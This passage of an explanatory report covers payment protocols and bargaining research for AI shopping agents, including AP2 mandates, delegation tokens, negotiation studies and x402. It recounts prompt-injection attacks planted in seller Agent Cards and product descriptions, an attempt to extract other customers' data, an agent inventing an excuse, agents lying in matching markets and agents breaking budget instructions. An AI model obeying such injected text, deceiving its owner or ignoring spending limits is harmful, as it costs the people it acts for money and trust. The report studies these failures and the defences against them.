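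A "user-signed" mandate may not carry the user's own signature. In one of AP2's two models, an outside issuer has given the user a credential, and sellers rely on that issuer to guarantee the trusted surface. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs for the user, so the signature shows only that the supplier claims to have the user's consent. The supplier must keep its signing key where the agent can't access it, since an agent with the key could approve its own spending.

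AP2 has no equivalent mandate to limit what the seller's agent may sell or how cheaply. B's signature on the order is evidence of what B offered, but if B's agent signs an order for $2 by mistake, A cannot tell from the documents whether anyone at B allowed it.

### A $250 mandate, tried on three orders

Say the manager signs a mandate for data labelling, with a limit of $250 and an expiry date of 31 October 2026. She names no sellers, because the agent has not found one yet.

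AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines payment limits in cents, so the manager's $250 limit should appear as 25000. But an example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read 25000 as dollars would raise her limit a hundredfold.

Limiting purchases by category is harder. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on merchants and on particular items, identified by item number. Neither it nor the Payment Mandate defines a limit by category, although PayPal listed product categories among the conditions a user could set in the first version. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so A could add one for data labelling, but the seller's software would have to support it. If it doesn't, the seller returns an error, and the agent can ask the manager to approve the order herself. The three orders below assume that the sellers support the new limit.

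| Order placed on 12 October | Within $250? | Data labelling? | Before expiry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B labels 10,000 reviews for $200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| B labels them overnight for $280 | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Firm D labels them for $249 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The credential provider issues no token for the second order because $280 is over the limit. Without a token, B can't collect the money, even if A's agent preferred overnight delivery.

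The third order passes because every signature is valid and every limit holds, although the manager would not have wanted it. D has planted a prompt injection in its Agent Card that steers A's agent towards D. D charges $49 more than B and delivers sham labels. A pays $249 and later loses $2,000 by acting on the labels. An unwanted order could also pass without an attacker, if A's agent chose badly or ordered labels for the wrong product's reviews. The mandates and receipts would be useful evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not settle who bears the loss.

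The $250 limit applies to each order separately. If a hijacked agent signed five orders for $250 against the same open mandate, each would pass when checked alone, and A could lose $1,250. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, and it requires ordinary code outside the language model to enforce this rule. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also allows credential providers and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. If A wants repeat purchases, it can add a budget that caps the total. Somebody then has to track the spending, and a second credential provider might not know what the agent had spent through the first.

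### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

Mastercard developed a closely related design, Verifiable Intent, with Google and announced it on 5 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*. The design is meant to record the buyer's instructions so that a bank, a card network and a seller can each check them without relying on another company's private logs.

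The record has up to three layers. A credential provider creates the first, which links the manager and her payment card to a key on her device. This layer lasts about a year, according to the project description that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. She uses that key to sign the second layer, which contains either a final order or a set of limits for her agent. If she signs limits, the agent adds a third layer containing the purchase it chose. According to the website Legal Context Protocol, the second layer lasts about 15 minutes when she approves the order herself, and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent acts alone.

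The limits largely match AP2's. Those in a draft posted at the IETF include permitted merchants, items and payees. Legal Context Protocol also mentions merchant categories, which would bring A closer to a rule for data labelling. But a merchant category normally describes the seller's line of business, so a labelling firm could sell A something else and still be within the limit.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, presents the two designs as complementary. In his account, AP2 defines what the user has consented to and passes that information between the parties, while Verifiable Intent proves the consent. The designs overlap, since AP2's mandates are signed evidence too. Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, and Mastercard says it is meant to work with other agent protocols and with rival payment networks.

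The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords at login. On 28 April 2026 it announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. It assigned both to its payments working group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people hand tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents. Having both card networks involved should make a common format more likely, which would spare sellers from supporting a separate one for each network.

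The contributions are a starting point for FIDO's own specifications. An August 2026 copy of AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still covers version 0.2 and says that standardisation will continue in the FIDO groups. The 25 August edition of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online ordering, lets a business declare that it supports AP2 mandates (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*). But Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test for their August paper and had to build their own.

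### Passing on only part of an agent's authority

AP2 deals with one shopping agent at a time. Its designers say a mandate could in principle pass from one shopping agent to another, but version 0.2 doesn't cover this.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and co-authors, gives a more general account of delegation. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one service with an account at another. The scheme uses three signed tokens: one identifies the person, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and lists what the agent may do for that person. A service that receives a request can then check whom the agent acts for and whether the request is on the list. The paper also proposes translating instructions in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can audit.

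The approach extends to a chain of agents if each agent can pass on only part of its own authority. Data access is a better example of this than payment, because the $50 that B pays C is B's own money and needs B's permission, not A's. Suppose A lets B's agent read the 10,000 reviews until 31 October. B's agent gives C's agent a token that covers only the foreign-language reviews and is valid until 20 October. C's agent could give a helper even narrower access, but it can't give anyone access to the English reviews, because B's agent never gave it that access.

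If *P*₀ is the set of actions that A allowed, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sets listed in the tokens that follow, the last agent may do at most

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ,

which is whatever every token in the chain allows. In practice this means the earliest expiry date and the lowest spending limit anywhere in the chain. The service that holds the reviews can enforce the rule by checking every signature and refusing any token that adds something its parent lacked.

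In 2014, Google researchers described a compact way to do this with tokens called macaroons. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature, then passes on only the new signature. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way but can't remove any, because it can't work out the old signature from the new one.

Narrowing works less well for money, because several agents can draw on the same limit. If A's agent may spend $250 and authorizes three helpers to spend $100 each, every helper has less authority than A's agent, but together they can spend $300. Preventing this requires a shared count of what all of them have spent, just as it does when one agent uses a mandate repeatedly.

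### Valid signatures on bad purchases

The main objection to mandates is that they prove an agent has permission to spend, but not that it has good judgement. An agent that an attacker has manipulated can still misspend within its limits, as happened with firm D. AP2's security guidance largely accepts this. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. According to the guidance, the limits keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded" even when the agent chooses badly.

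This works well for the payment itself, provided somebody stops the agent from reusing the mandate. But like any spending cap, it doesn't protect A from losing $2,000 by using bad labels.

Two groups have tested how easily an attacker can exploit this gap. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked sensible products first. The team then hid instructions in one product's description, as a dishonest merchant could. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request. In a separate test, the team played a dishonest user who tried to talk the system into revealing other customers' data. The system revealed the data in two of ten trials and made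 a partial attempt to do so in three more.

These numbers come from one 2025 model, so we can't infer much from them about how often newer models would fail. With only two leaks in ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. A person also had to approve each purchase, so a top ranking did not guarantee a sale. In the kind of deal A wants to make, nobody would be there to approve the purchase, so the same weakness would matter more.

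Aviv and colleagues studied version 0.2 more systematically. They listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of them. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system, along with countermeasures. Their analysis assumes that attackers can't forge signatures and that the software follows AP2's rules for building and linking mandates. The attacker instead manipulates what the agent reads before it signs, such as catalogue entries and messages from other agents, which the mandates don't protect. Their study supports the objection more strongly than the shoe test does, because it covers the current version and doesn't rely on one model's failure rate. But a test system can't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-run business.

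The agent also drafts the open mandate that the manager signs. If it has already read something malicious, it could propose looser limits than the job needs, such as $2,500 instead of $250. The trusted surface would display the figure correctly, but signing in advance still relies on the manager to notice that it is too high.

### What tighter limits cost

A can narrow the mandate. A list of approved sellers would have stopped the order from D, because the credential provider would have seen that D wasn't on it. But A's agent could then hire only firms that A already knew, which would remove much of the benefit of searching for new ones. Naming exact items is stricter still, and it suits shoes better than services, because A would have to know B's item number for the labelling job before its agent had found B. A lower price limit is easier to set, but a limit of $190 would have ruled out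 B's honest offer along with D's.

A mandate that expires soon gives an attacker less time to use it, though it can't prevent a bad order placed in the first five minutes. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates on its site last one hour. An hour may be enough to hire a labeller, but AP2's documentation also describes tasks that might take weeks, such as buying shoes once their price falls below $100. For such tasks, the manager has to accept a long-lived mandate or take the time to keep renewing a short one.

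A can also require its agent to get the manager's approval for any order above a threshold. AP2 defines no such rule, but A can get the same effect by signing a mandate for orders up to, say, $100 and having the manager approve larger ones directly. If the agent places 400 orders a month and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take the manager 20 hours. If only 40 are over $100, the threshold would cut that to two hours. A long queue of requests would also tempt her to approve them without reading.

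An attacker who guessed the threshold could charge $99. More importantly, price is a poor guide to harm, as the labelling job shows. It would probably be better for A to ask the manager about new sellers, whatever they charge. She could use the open mandate to list the firms she already trusts, and approve any other firm's first order herself. A could still search and bargain without her, and she would have seen D's name before A paid. This wouldn't protect A from a trusted firm whose work had got worse, and the manager would still need some reason to think a new seller was good.

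Some protections barely reduce an agent's autonomy. AP2 suggests keeping the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, so a hijacked model can't approve an order outside the limits. Debi and colleagues recommend a similar check before the agent can reach sensitive data, and filters that look for hidden instructions in whatever the agent reads. The code can enforce any rule that A can state exactly, which excludes "choose a labeller who will read the reviews". Debi and colleagues haven't measured how much useful trade the stricter limits would block, and they leave the trade-offs between defences to future tests.

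## How agents choose and bargain

A mandate caps what A's agent may pay, but the agent still has to choose a seller and agree on a price. B profits from honest work at any price above $120, and A's manager has allowed up to $250. The two agents determine the price within that range and whether A's agent considers any offer besides B's. Researchers have mostly studied such choices in simulations, with one notable exception.

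### An office market with real goods

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco (*Project Deal*, Anthropic, 2026). Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings on the office chat system, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with anyone.

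Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real only after taking a survey about all four.

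In the table, *p* is the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the model or the instructions made no difference.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
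| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7), with Opus | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Price paid by a buyer who asked for aggressive bargaining | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The average price was about $20, so using the stronger model gained a buyer or seller roughly 12–13% of the price. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was. The estimates of Opus's advantage cover only deals that closed, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

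People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They could see the results of all four markets while they answered, but not which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

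Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining gap of about $1 could easily have been chance. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that did find differences between prompting strategies.

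The buyers and sellers were colleagues who met at the end of the week to swap the goods, so delivery was never in doubt. Anthropic operated the agents on both sides and settled payments through gift cards. The experiment is therefore good evidence about bargaining, but it provides almost no evidence about trust between strangers.

A person watching would still have caught some mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up.

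### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulated a larger and less friendly market. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and placed an order. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

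They measured a customer's gain from an order as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the customer would get out of a suitable order, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22, and an agent that finds it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains its customer $12. If that restaurant has no live music, the customer is $10 down. Adding up all the customers' gains gives consumer welfare, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

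When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With a more realistic keyword search, the commercial models still did better than an imaginary shopper who knew every price but none of the amenities. This suggests that asking questions before buying helps.

Longer lists of search results led the agents to make worse choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists started talking to unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

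The most striking result was the agents' preference for early offers. Across the models, agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller in at least one test, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

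Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but it would reward businesses more for replying quickly than for improving their work. In the labelling job, this could favour the worst sellers, because a sham could quote immediately while an honest labeller would want to read some of the reviews first. An employee of A would probably have asked for three quotes, and might have questioned how a seller could price 10,000 reviews in a second.

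The models differed most when businesses tried to manipulate them with fake awards, invented customer praise, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although a strong injection diverted about half of Gemini's restaurant payments. Injections often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models to the manipulator, and fake awards and praise also swayed the small models.

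### Do newer models still do this?

Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in that study, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the reply-speed test on models from 2026. The closest newer evidence is about list order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, then swapped the order and asked again. Five weak models, including Llama 3.1 8B, picked the earlier listing 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, based their choices at least partly on the hotels themselves.

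That is encouraging, but Kireyev counted a model as locked to one position only if it chose that position more than 85% of the time, and the worst of the 23 still picked the earlier listing about 81% of the time. The models also saw all the hotels at once, so the test cannot show whether an agent with one offer would wait for a second. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 study of AI shoppers, still reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

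Kireyev's results also show that the choice of model can greatly affect what an agent pays, even when nobody is trying to cheat. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 extra for one more point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. If A switched its agent to a model that was cheaper to run, the agent might hire more expensive labellers for reasons that don't appear in its instructions.

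### Generous budgets and bad bargains

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of 50 products (cars, electronics and homes). Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

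Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while GPT-4.1, o3 and both DeepSeek models stayed below 3%. This happened only when the budget was below the list price, where the right choice was often to walk away. Some seller agents sold below cost, which Qwen2.5-7B did in 7.9% of cases.

When buyers had plenty of money, several models sometimes paid more than the list price. This typically happened after the seller asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and then accepted a price close to that amount. Checking the list price would have been enough to avoid the mistake. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

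Agents with high budgets also settled too early, often accepting the first price their budget would cover. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer who can't afford the list price can only buy at a discount. But the gap is still a bad sign for A, whose agent might treat any price under $250 as good enough.

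The opposite failure was deadlock. Some weak buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept requesting a lower price after the seller had given its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out.

As in the office market, having the weaker agent cost money. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more, while sellers with weaker agents took in 7–14% less. These percentages mostly reflect the homes, whose prices dominated the average. The wholesale costs were also guesses by GPT-4o. The study is more useful for identifying mistakes to look for than for estimating how often current agents make them.

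### Measuring agents against theory

A lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller, so prices alone cannot show whether two agents bargained well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares agents' bargaining over supply-chain contracts with what economic theory recommends. The study covers 9,840 negotiations with nine models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

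In the game, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. In the main runs, each round of delay also reduces the value of a deal by an amount both agents know.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each side's plan is the best reply to the other's given its beliefs, which it updates from the other's moves by the rules of probability. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its level of demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that settles the deal in round two. Across all cases, bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

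The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, but they agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the value available before any penalty for delay. Sellers who opened tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two demand levels, whereas theory calls for an offer whose acceptance or refusal reveals the demand level. After the penalty, the agents kept only 66% of the value, compared with 96% in theory. Liang and Xu treat the 66% figure as a stress test, because a round between two agents takes seconds and delay in practice might cost a firm very little.

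Loss-making deals matter more in practice. Both agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. The companies' older, cheaper models still made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. GPT-4o-mini was the worst at 36.2%. Most of the mistakes were buyers overestimating their revenue, which a simple calculation would have caught.

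Liang and Xu also found that the office market's lesson, that the stronger model wins, held among one company's models but not between companies. GPT-5.2 made $931 on average selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. But Qwen3-Max, a flagship, kept only 27% of the value when it sold to the other two flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. A firm therefore can't tell from a general ranking of models how its agent will do against a particular counterparty. The study included no Claude models, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's numbers.

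Numerical instructions also mattered. Liang and Xu could explain only about 15% of the variation in how the two sides split the value, and the patience figures in the prompts accounted for 90% of that explained variation. This may fit with the finding that aggressive instructions had no detectable effect in the office market. There, too, the sellers who got more money had named higher prices, although they may also have had better things to sell.

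Opening offers similarly influence agents. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models bargain with copies of themselves and found that the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with correlations of about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those correlations could partly reflect sellers with high costs asking for more and holding out for it, so changing only the opening price is a cleaner test. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, raised a camera's initial price from $520 to $550, and three old Gemini models paid $5 to $15 more. When the buyer opened instead, two of the three paid less.

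*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied markets where many agents post bids and offers, and found that the first offer influenced even the opening offers from the other side, which had no need to match it. B's agent could exploit this by opening at $240. A human buyer would be susceptible too, but she might know what labelling usually costs.

### Rules that could do a person's job

The simplest substitute for a person collecting several quotes is a waiting period. A's software could gather offers until a deadline, shuffle them, and only then show them to the model. None of these experiments tested such a wait, but it looks promising because most of the models in Kireyev's study compared hotels that they saw together. The software could also ask the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and refer the choice to the manager if the answers differ. A's request should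 state the deadline so that honest sellers keep their offers open until then.

Zhu and colleagues asked their buyer agents to keep the budget secret, but many revealed it anyway. A stronger way to hide it would be to never give the model the number. Ordinary code would hold the $250 limit and reject any deal above it, while the model bargained towards a lower target such as $160. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, but their agents got bigger discounts when they had smaller budgets. AP2 doesn't hide the limit from the agent, which drafts the mandate itself.

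B can discover A's limit even when it is hidden. If B starts at $300 and drops its price by $5 after each refusal, it will end up within $5 of that limit unless the agent holds out for a lower price. The code should therefore end the talks after a few refusals.

Liang and Xu tested giving an agent a patience figure that differed from its owner's real one. When the owner lost little by waiting, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt described them as less patient than their owner was. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the true figure. So a false figure can improve an agent's results, but a firm would have to test this with its own model, in the role the agent will play.

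The study also tested a ban on free text. When agents could exchange only numbers, agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the differences between companies' models remained. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, so the ban changed who gained. A ban might also stop a counterparty from planting instructions in its messages, but the study didn't look at that. A and B would still need words to agree on what counts as a positive review.

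Liang and Xu recommend a limit on rounds and an automatic check that a deal is profitable. Their games stopped at ten rounds and Zhu's at 30, but neither study varied the limit to find a good one. A very low limit could lead to worse deals, because the flagship models took more rounds than the weakest and captured more value. The profit check is easier to justify, and for B it could be one line of code that refuses any price below $120.

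### Sealed bids and invisible quality

In a sealed-bid auction, sellers can't see each other's prices and gain nothing by replying first. A could choose the seller with the lowest price and pay it the second-lowest price, a variant of the rule that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose three honest labellers have costs of $120, $140 and $165, and each asks for its cost. B, whose cost is $120, wins and receives $140. Asking for more wouldn't raise B's payment if it won, and might lose it a profitable job. Asking for less could only win it extra jobs that pay below its cost.

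Researchers have tested how well agents handle rules like this, but not whether the rules correct the preference for early offers. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares how four families of models bid in sealed-bid auctions and in auctions where each bidder decides whether to stay in as the price rises. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies systems that pair up participants according to their stated preferences. Systems in which honesty is the best strategy worked even better with agents than with people, but when lying gave them an advantage, the agents lied extensively. Market designers should probably assume that agents will find any loopholes.

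Sealed bids could also run over existing protocols. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) sets out an auction format for A2A messages. Each bidder sends a hash of its bid combined with a random number, and reveals the random number later so that everyone can check the bid hasn't changed. In the example format, bidders also send the auctioneer the bid itself at the start, so if A runs the auction, the sellers have to trust A not to leak early bids to a favourite. Bidders could avoid this by sending only the hash until bidding closes.

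However, an auction on price alone is dangerous when the buyer can't see quality. A sham labeller with costs of $20 would ask for $20, beat B and collect $120. Haggling has the same flaw, because the harder A's agent pushes the price down, the more likely it is that only a sham will accept.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) suggests that agents are bad at spotting this. GPT-5.1 agents traded services that a buyer can't properly judge even afterwards, as with some car repairs. In one-off deals, the sellers' prices regularly left buyers worse off on average, so buyers stayed away and the market largely broke down. People in comparable experiments cooperated considerably more often. When the same agents met repeatedly, prices fell and buyers came back, but sellers often cheated them. The buyers looked mostly at the price and ignored what it implied about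 the seller's incentives. Prompting the agents to care about others made them more honest but did not improve their pricing.

Someone who knew the trade would doubt that anyone could read 10,000 reviews for $60. A's software could also reject suspiciously low quotes, but a sham seller would soon learn to quote $130 and keep the extra money.

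## Exchanging work for payment: prepayment, escrow and deposits

Suppose A's agent has agreed to buy labels from B for $200. One firm now has to act first. If A pays first, B can send sham labels and make a profit of $180 instead of $80. If B delivers first, A can refuse to pay, and B loses the $120 it spent on the work.

Splitting the job into batches reduces the risk. B could label 100 reviews at a time for $2 a batch. A would then risk at most $2 if B disappears, and B would risk at most the $1.20 that each batch costs it. But this only protects A against failures it notices. If A can't tell sham labels from real ones, it will pay for all 100 batches.

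### Why two strangers cannot guarantee a fair swap

Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for a solution. If both sides are honest and want to go through with the deal, each gets what it asked for. An honest side never has to wait forever to learn the outcome. If one side cheats, the honest side neither gains nor loses anything of value.

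A and B cannot guarantee all this by exchanging messages with each other alone. Even and Yacobi argued this in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner returned to it in a 1999 report on the impossibility of fair exchange without a trusted third party. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some procedure is always fair. It consists of messages back and forth, and it must end at some point.
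2. One of B's messages must then be the one that finally gives A the labels. It might contain the key to an encrypted file, for example.
3. B distrusts A, so B sends that message only if it already has the money.
4. There is therefore a moment when B has the money and A does not have the labels. If B stops there, it has cheated A, so the procedure was not fair after all.

*Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous network, where message delays have a known limit, unless everyone trusts some process in advance. Randomised procedures can get close to fairness, but they take many messages and usually assume that both sides have similar computing power.

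The result rules out a technical guarantee, but A and B might still trade because they hope to deal again or because each could sue the other.

A trusted third party can easily solve the problem. A sends the money to the third party, B sends it the labels, and it checks both and passes them on. But the third party then has to handle every deal, including the great majority in which nobody cheats.

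Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, working at IBM's Zurich laboratory, designed a protocol that needs the third party only when someone cheats or a computer crashes. Such protocols are called optimistic. Pagnia and colleagues describe a version for selling digital products, which would work like this for the labels:

1. B encrypts the labelled file with a new key. It then encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it.
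2. B sends A the encrypted file, the encrypted key and a signed statement of what it is selling and for how much.
3. A checks the signature and pays.
4. B sends A the key. If it doesn't, A takes the evidence to the third party, which recovers the key and gives it to A.

Asokan and colleagues designed their protocol mainly for exchanging digital signatures, which might represent an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. Software can check a signature exactly. With labels, the third party might recover the key, open the file and find nonsense. It could then prove that B had cheated but couldn't produce the labels.

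Pagnia and colleagues call checking the goods an "often neglected problem" in this field. They warn that a seller who knows the buyer's test can write something to pass it. If the buyer accepts any text with certain keywords, the seller may send only those keywords strung together. Fair exchange can ensure that A gets a file for its money, but somebody still has to judge the file's quality.

Pagnia and colleagues also advise that if a third party can reverse one side's contribution, that side should go first. A bank can reverse a card payment, but nobody can take back the labels once A has seen them, so A, the buyer, should pay first. The x402 payment protocol also has the buyer commit first, but that commitment cannot be reversed.

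### An x402 payment, step by step

At $200 for 10,000 reviews, each label costs two cents. Suppose B sells them one at a time through x402:

1. **Request.** A's agent sends B's server a review and asks for a label.
2. **Price.** The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. **Signed payment.** A's agent signs an authorisation to move two cents to that address, then repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation contains a one-time number to prevent reuse. No money has moved yet.
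4. **Verification.** The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks the signature and whether A's wallet holds enough.
5. **Work.** The server produces the label.
6. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and two cents move from A to B.
7. **Delivery.** The server sends A the label.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) places the work before settlement, while *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that a server may do both at once. Either way, B is at risk between verifying a payment and collecting it, because A's agent could pass the check and then empty its wallet, leaving B unpaid for its work. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* also found that real facilitators often broke basic security rules, with serious failures in both verification and settlement.

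A is at risk from the third step onwards, because once B has the signed authorisation, it can collect the money whether or not it sends a label. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) points out that the buyer cannot reverse a standard x402 payment, and that x402 has no hold on funds that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. A refund is a separate payment, so A depends on B to make it.

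x402 also lets A authorise a maximum and have B charge for actual use, or deposit money once and sign a voucher for each request. Neither option solves A's problem, because B still gets paid on the basis of A's signature and B's own records. The first option is also rare. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, and 185 came from a single address that had never settled a payment.

These risks hardly matter when A buys a single two-cent label, because A's agent can stop buying if B fails to deliver. They matter much more if A pays $200 in one payment for a job that takes several hours.

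### How much genuine trade x402 carries

Most x402 payments are about as small as the price of one label. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the end of September 2026, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). More than 87% of them were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, which covers the same study.

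The earlier counts by Ling and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues add up to more than the Chainalysis total. Chainalysis must therefore have used narrower counting rules, so we can't measure growth by comparing its total with theirs.

Monthly payment volume on x402 fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to data from the analysis firm Artemis cited in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Some of the lost volume may never have been real trade. Artemis's filter for fake activity flagged an average of 64% of transactions between 9 November and 7 February, and 90% on the worst day, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Outsiders can't check the filter because Artemis keeps its details secret to stop cheats from evading it.

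Two groups using different methods concluded that about half the money was not genuine trade. Ling and colleagues classed 54% of the value on Base as fictitious. TRM Labs removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut its total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million.

TRM Labs then estimated how much of the remainder came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. Its looser test counts any buyer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. The agents' estimated share ranges from 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025.

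TRM Labs acknowledges that this estimate may be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys the same service looks like a script. A's agent would fail even the looser test if it bought 10,000 labels at two cents each. But even the higher estimate is small. Payments of a few cents show that prepayment works technically, but they are poor evidence that strangers can safely prepay for $200 jobs.

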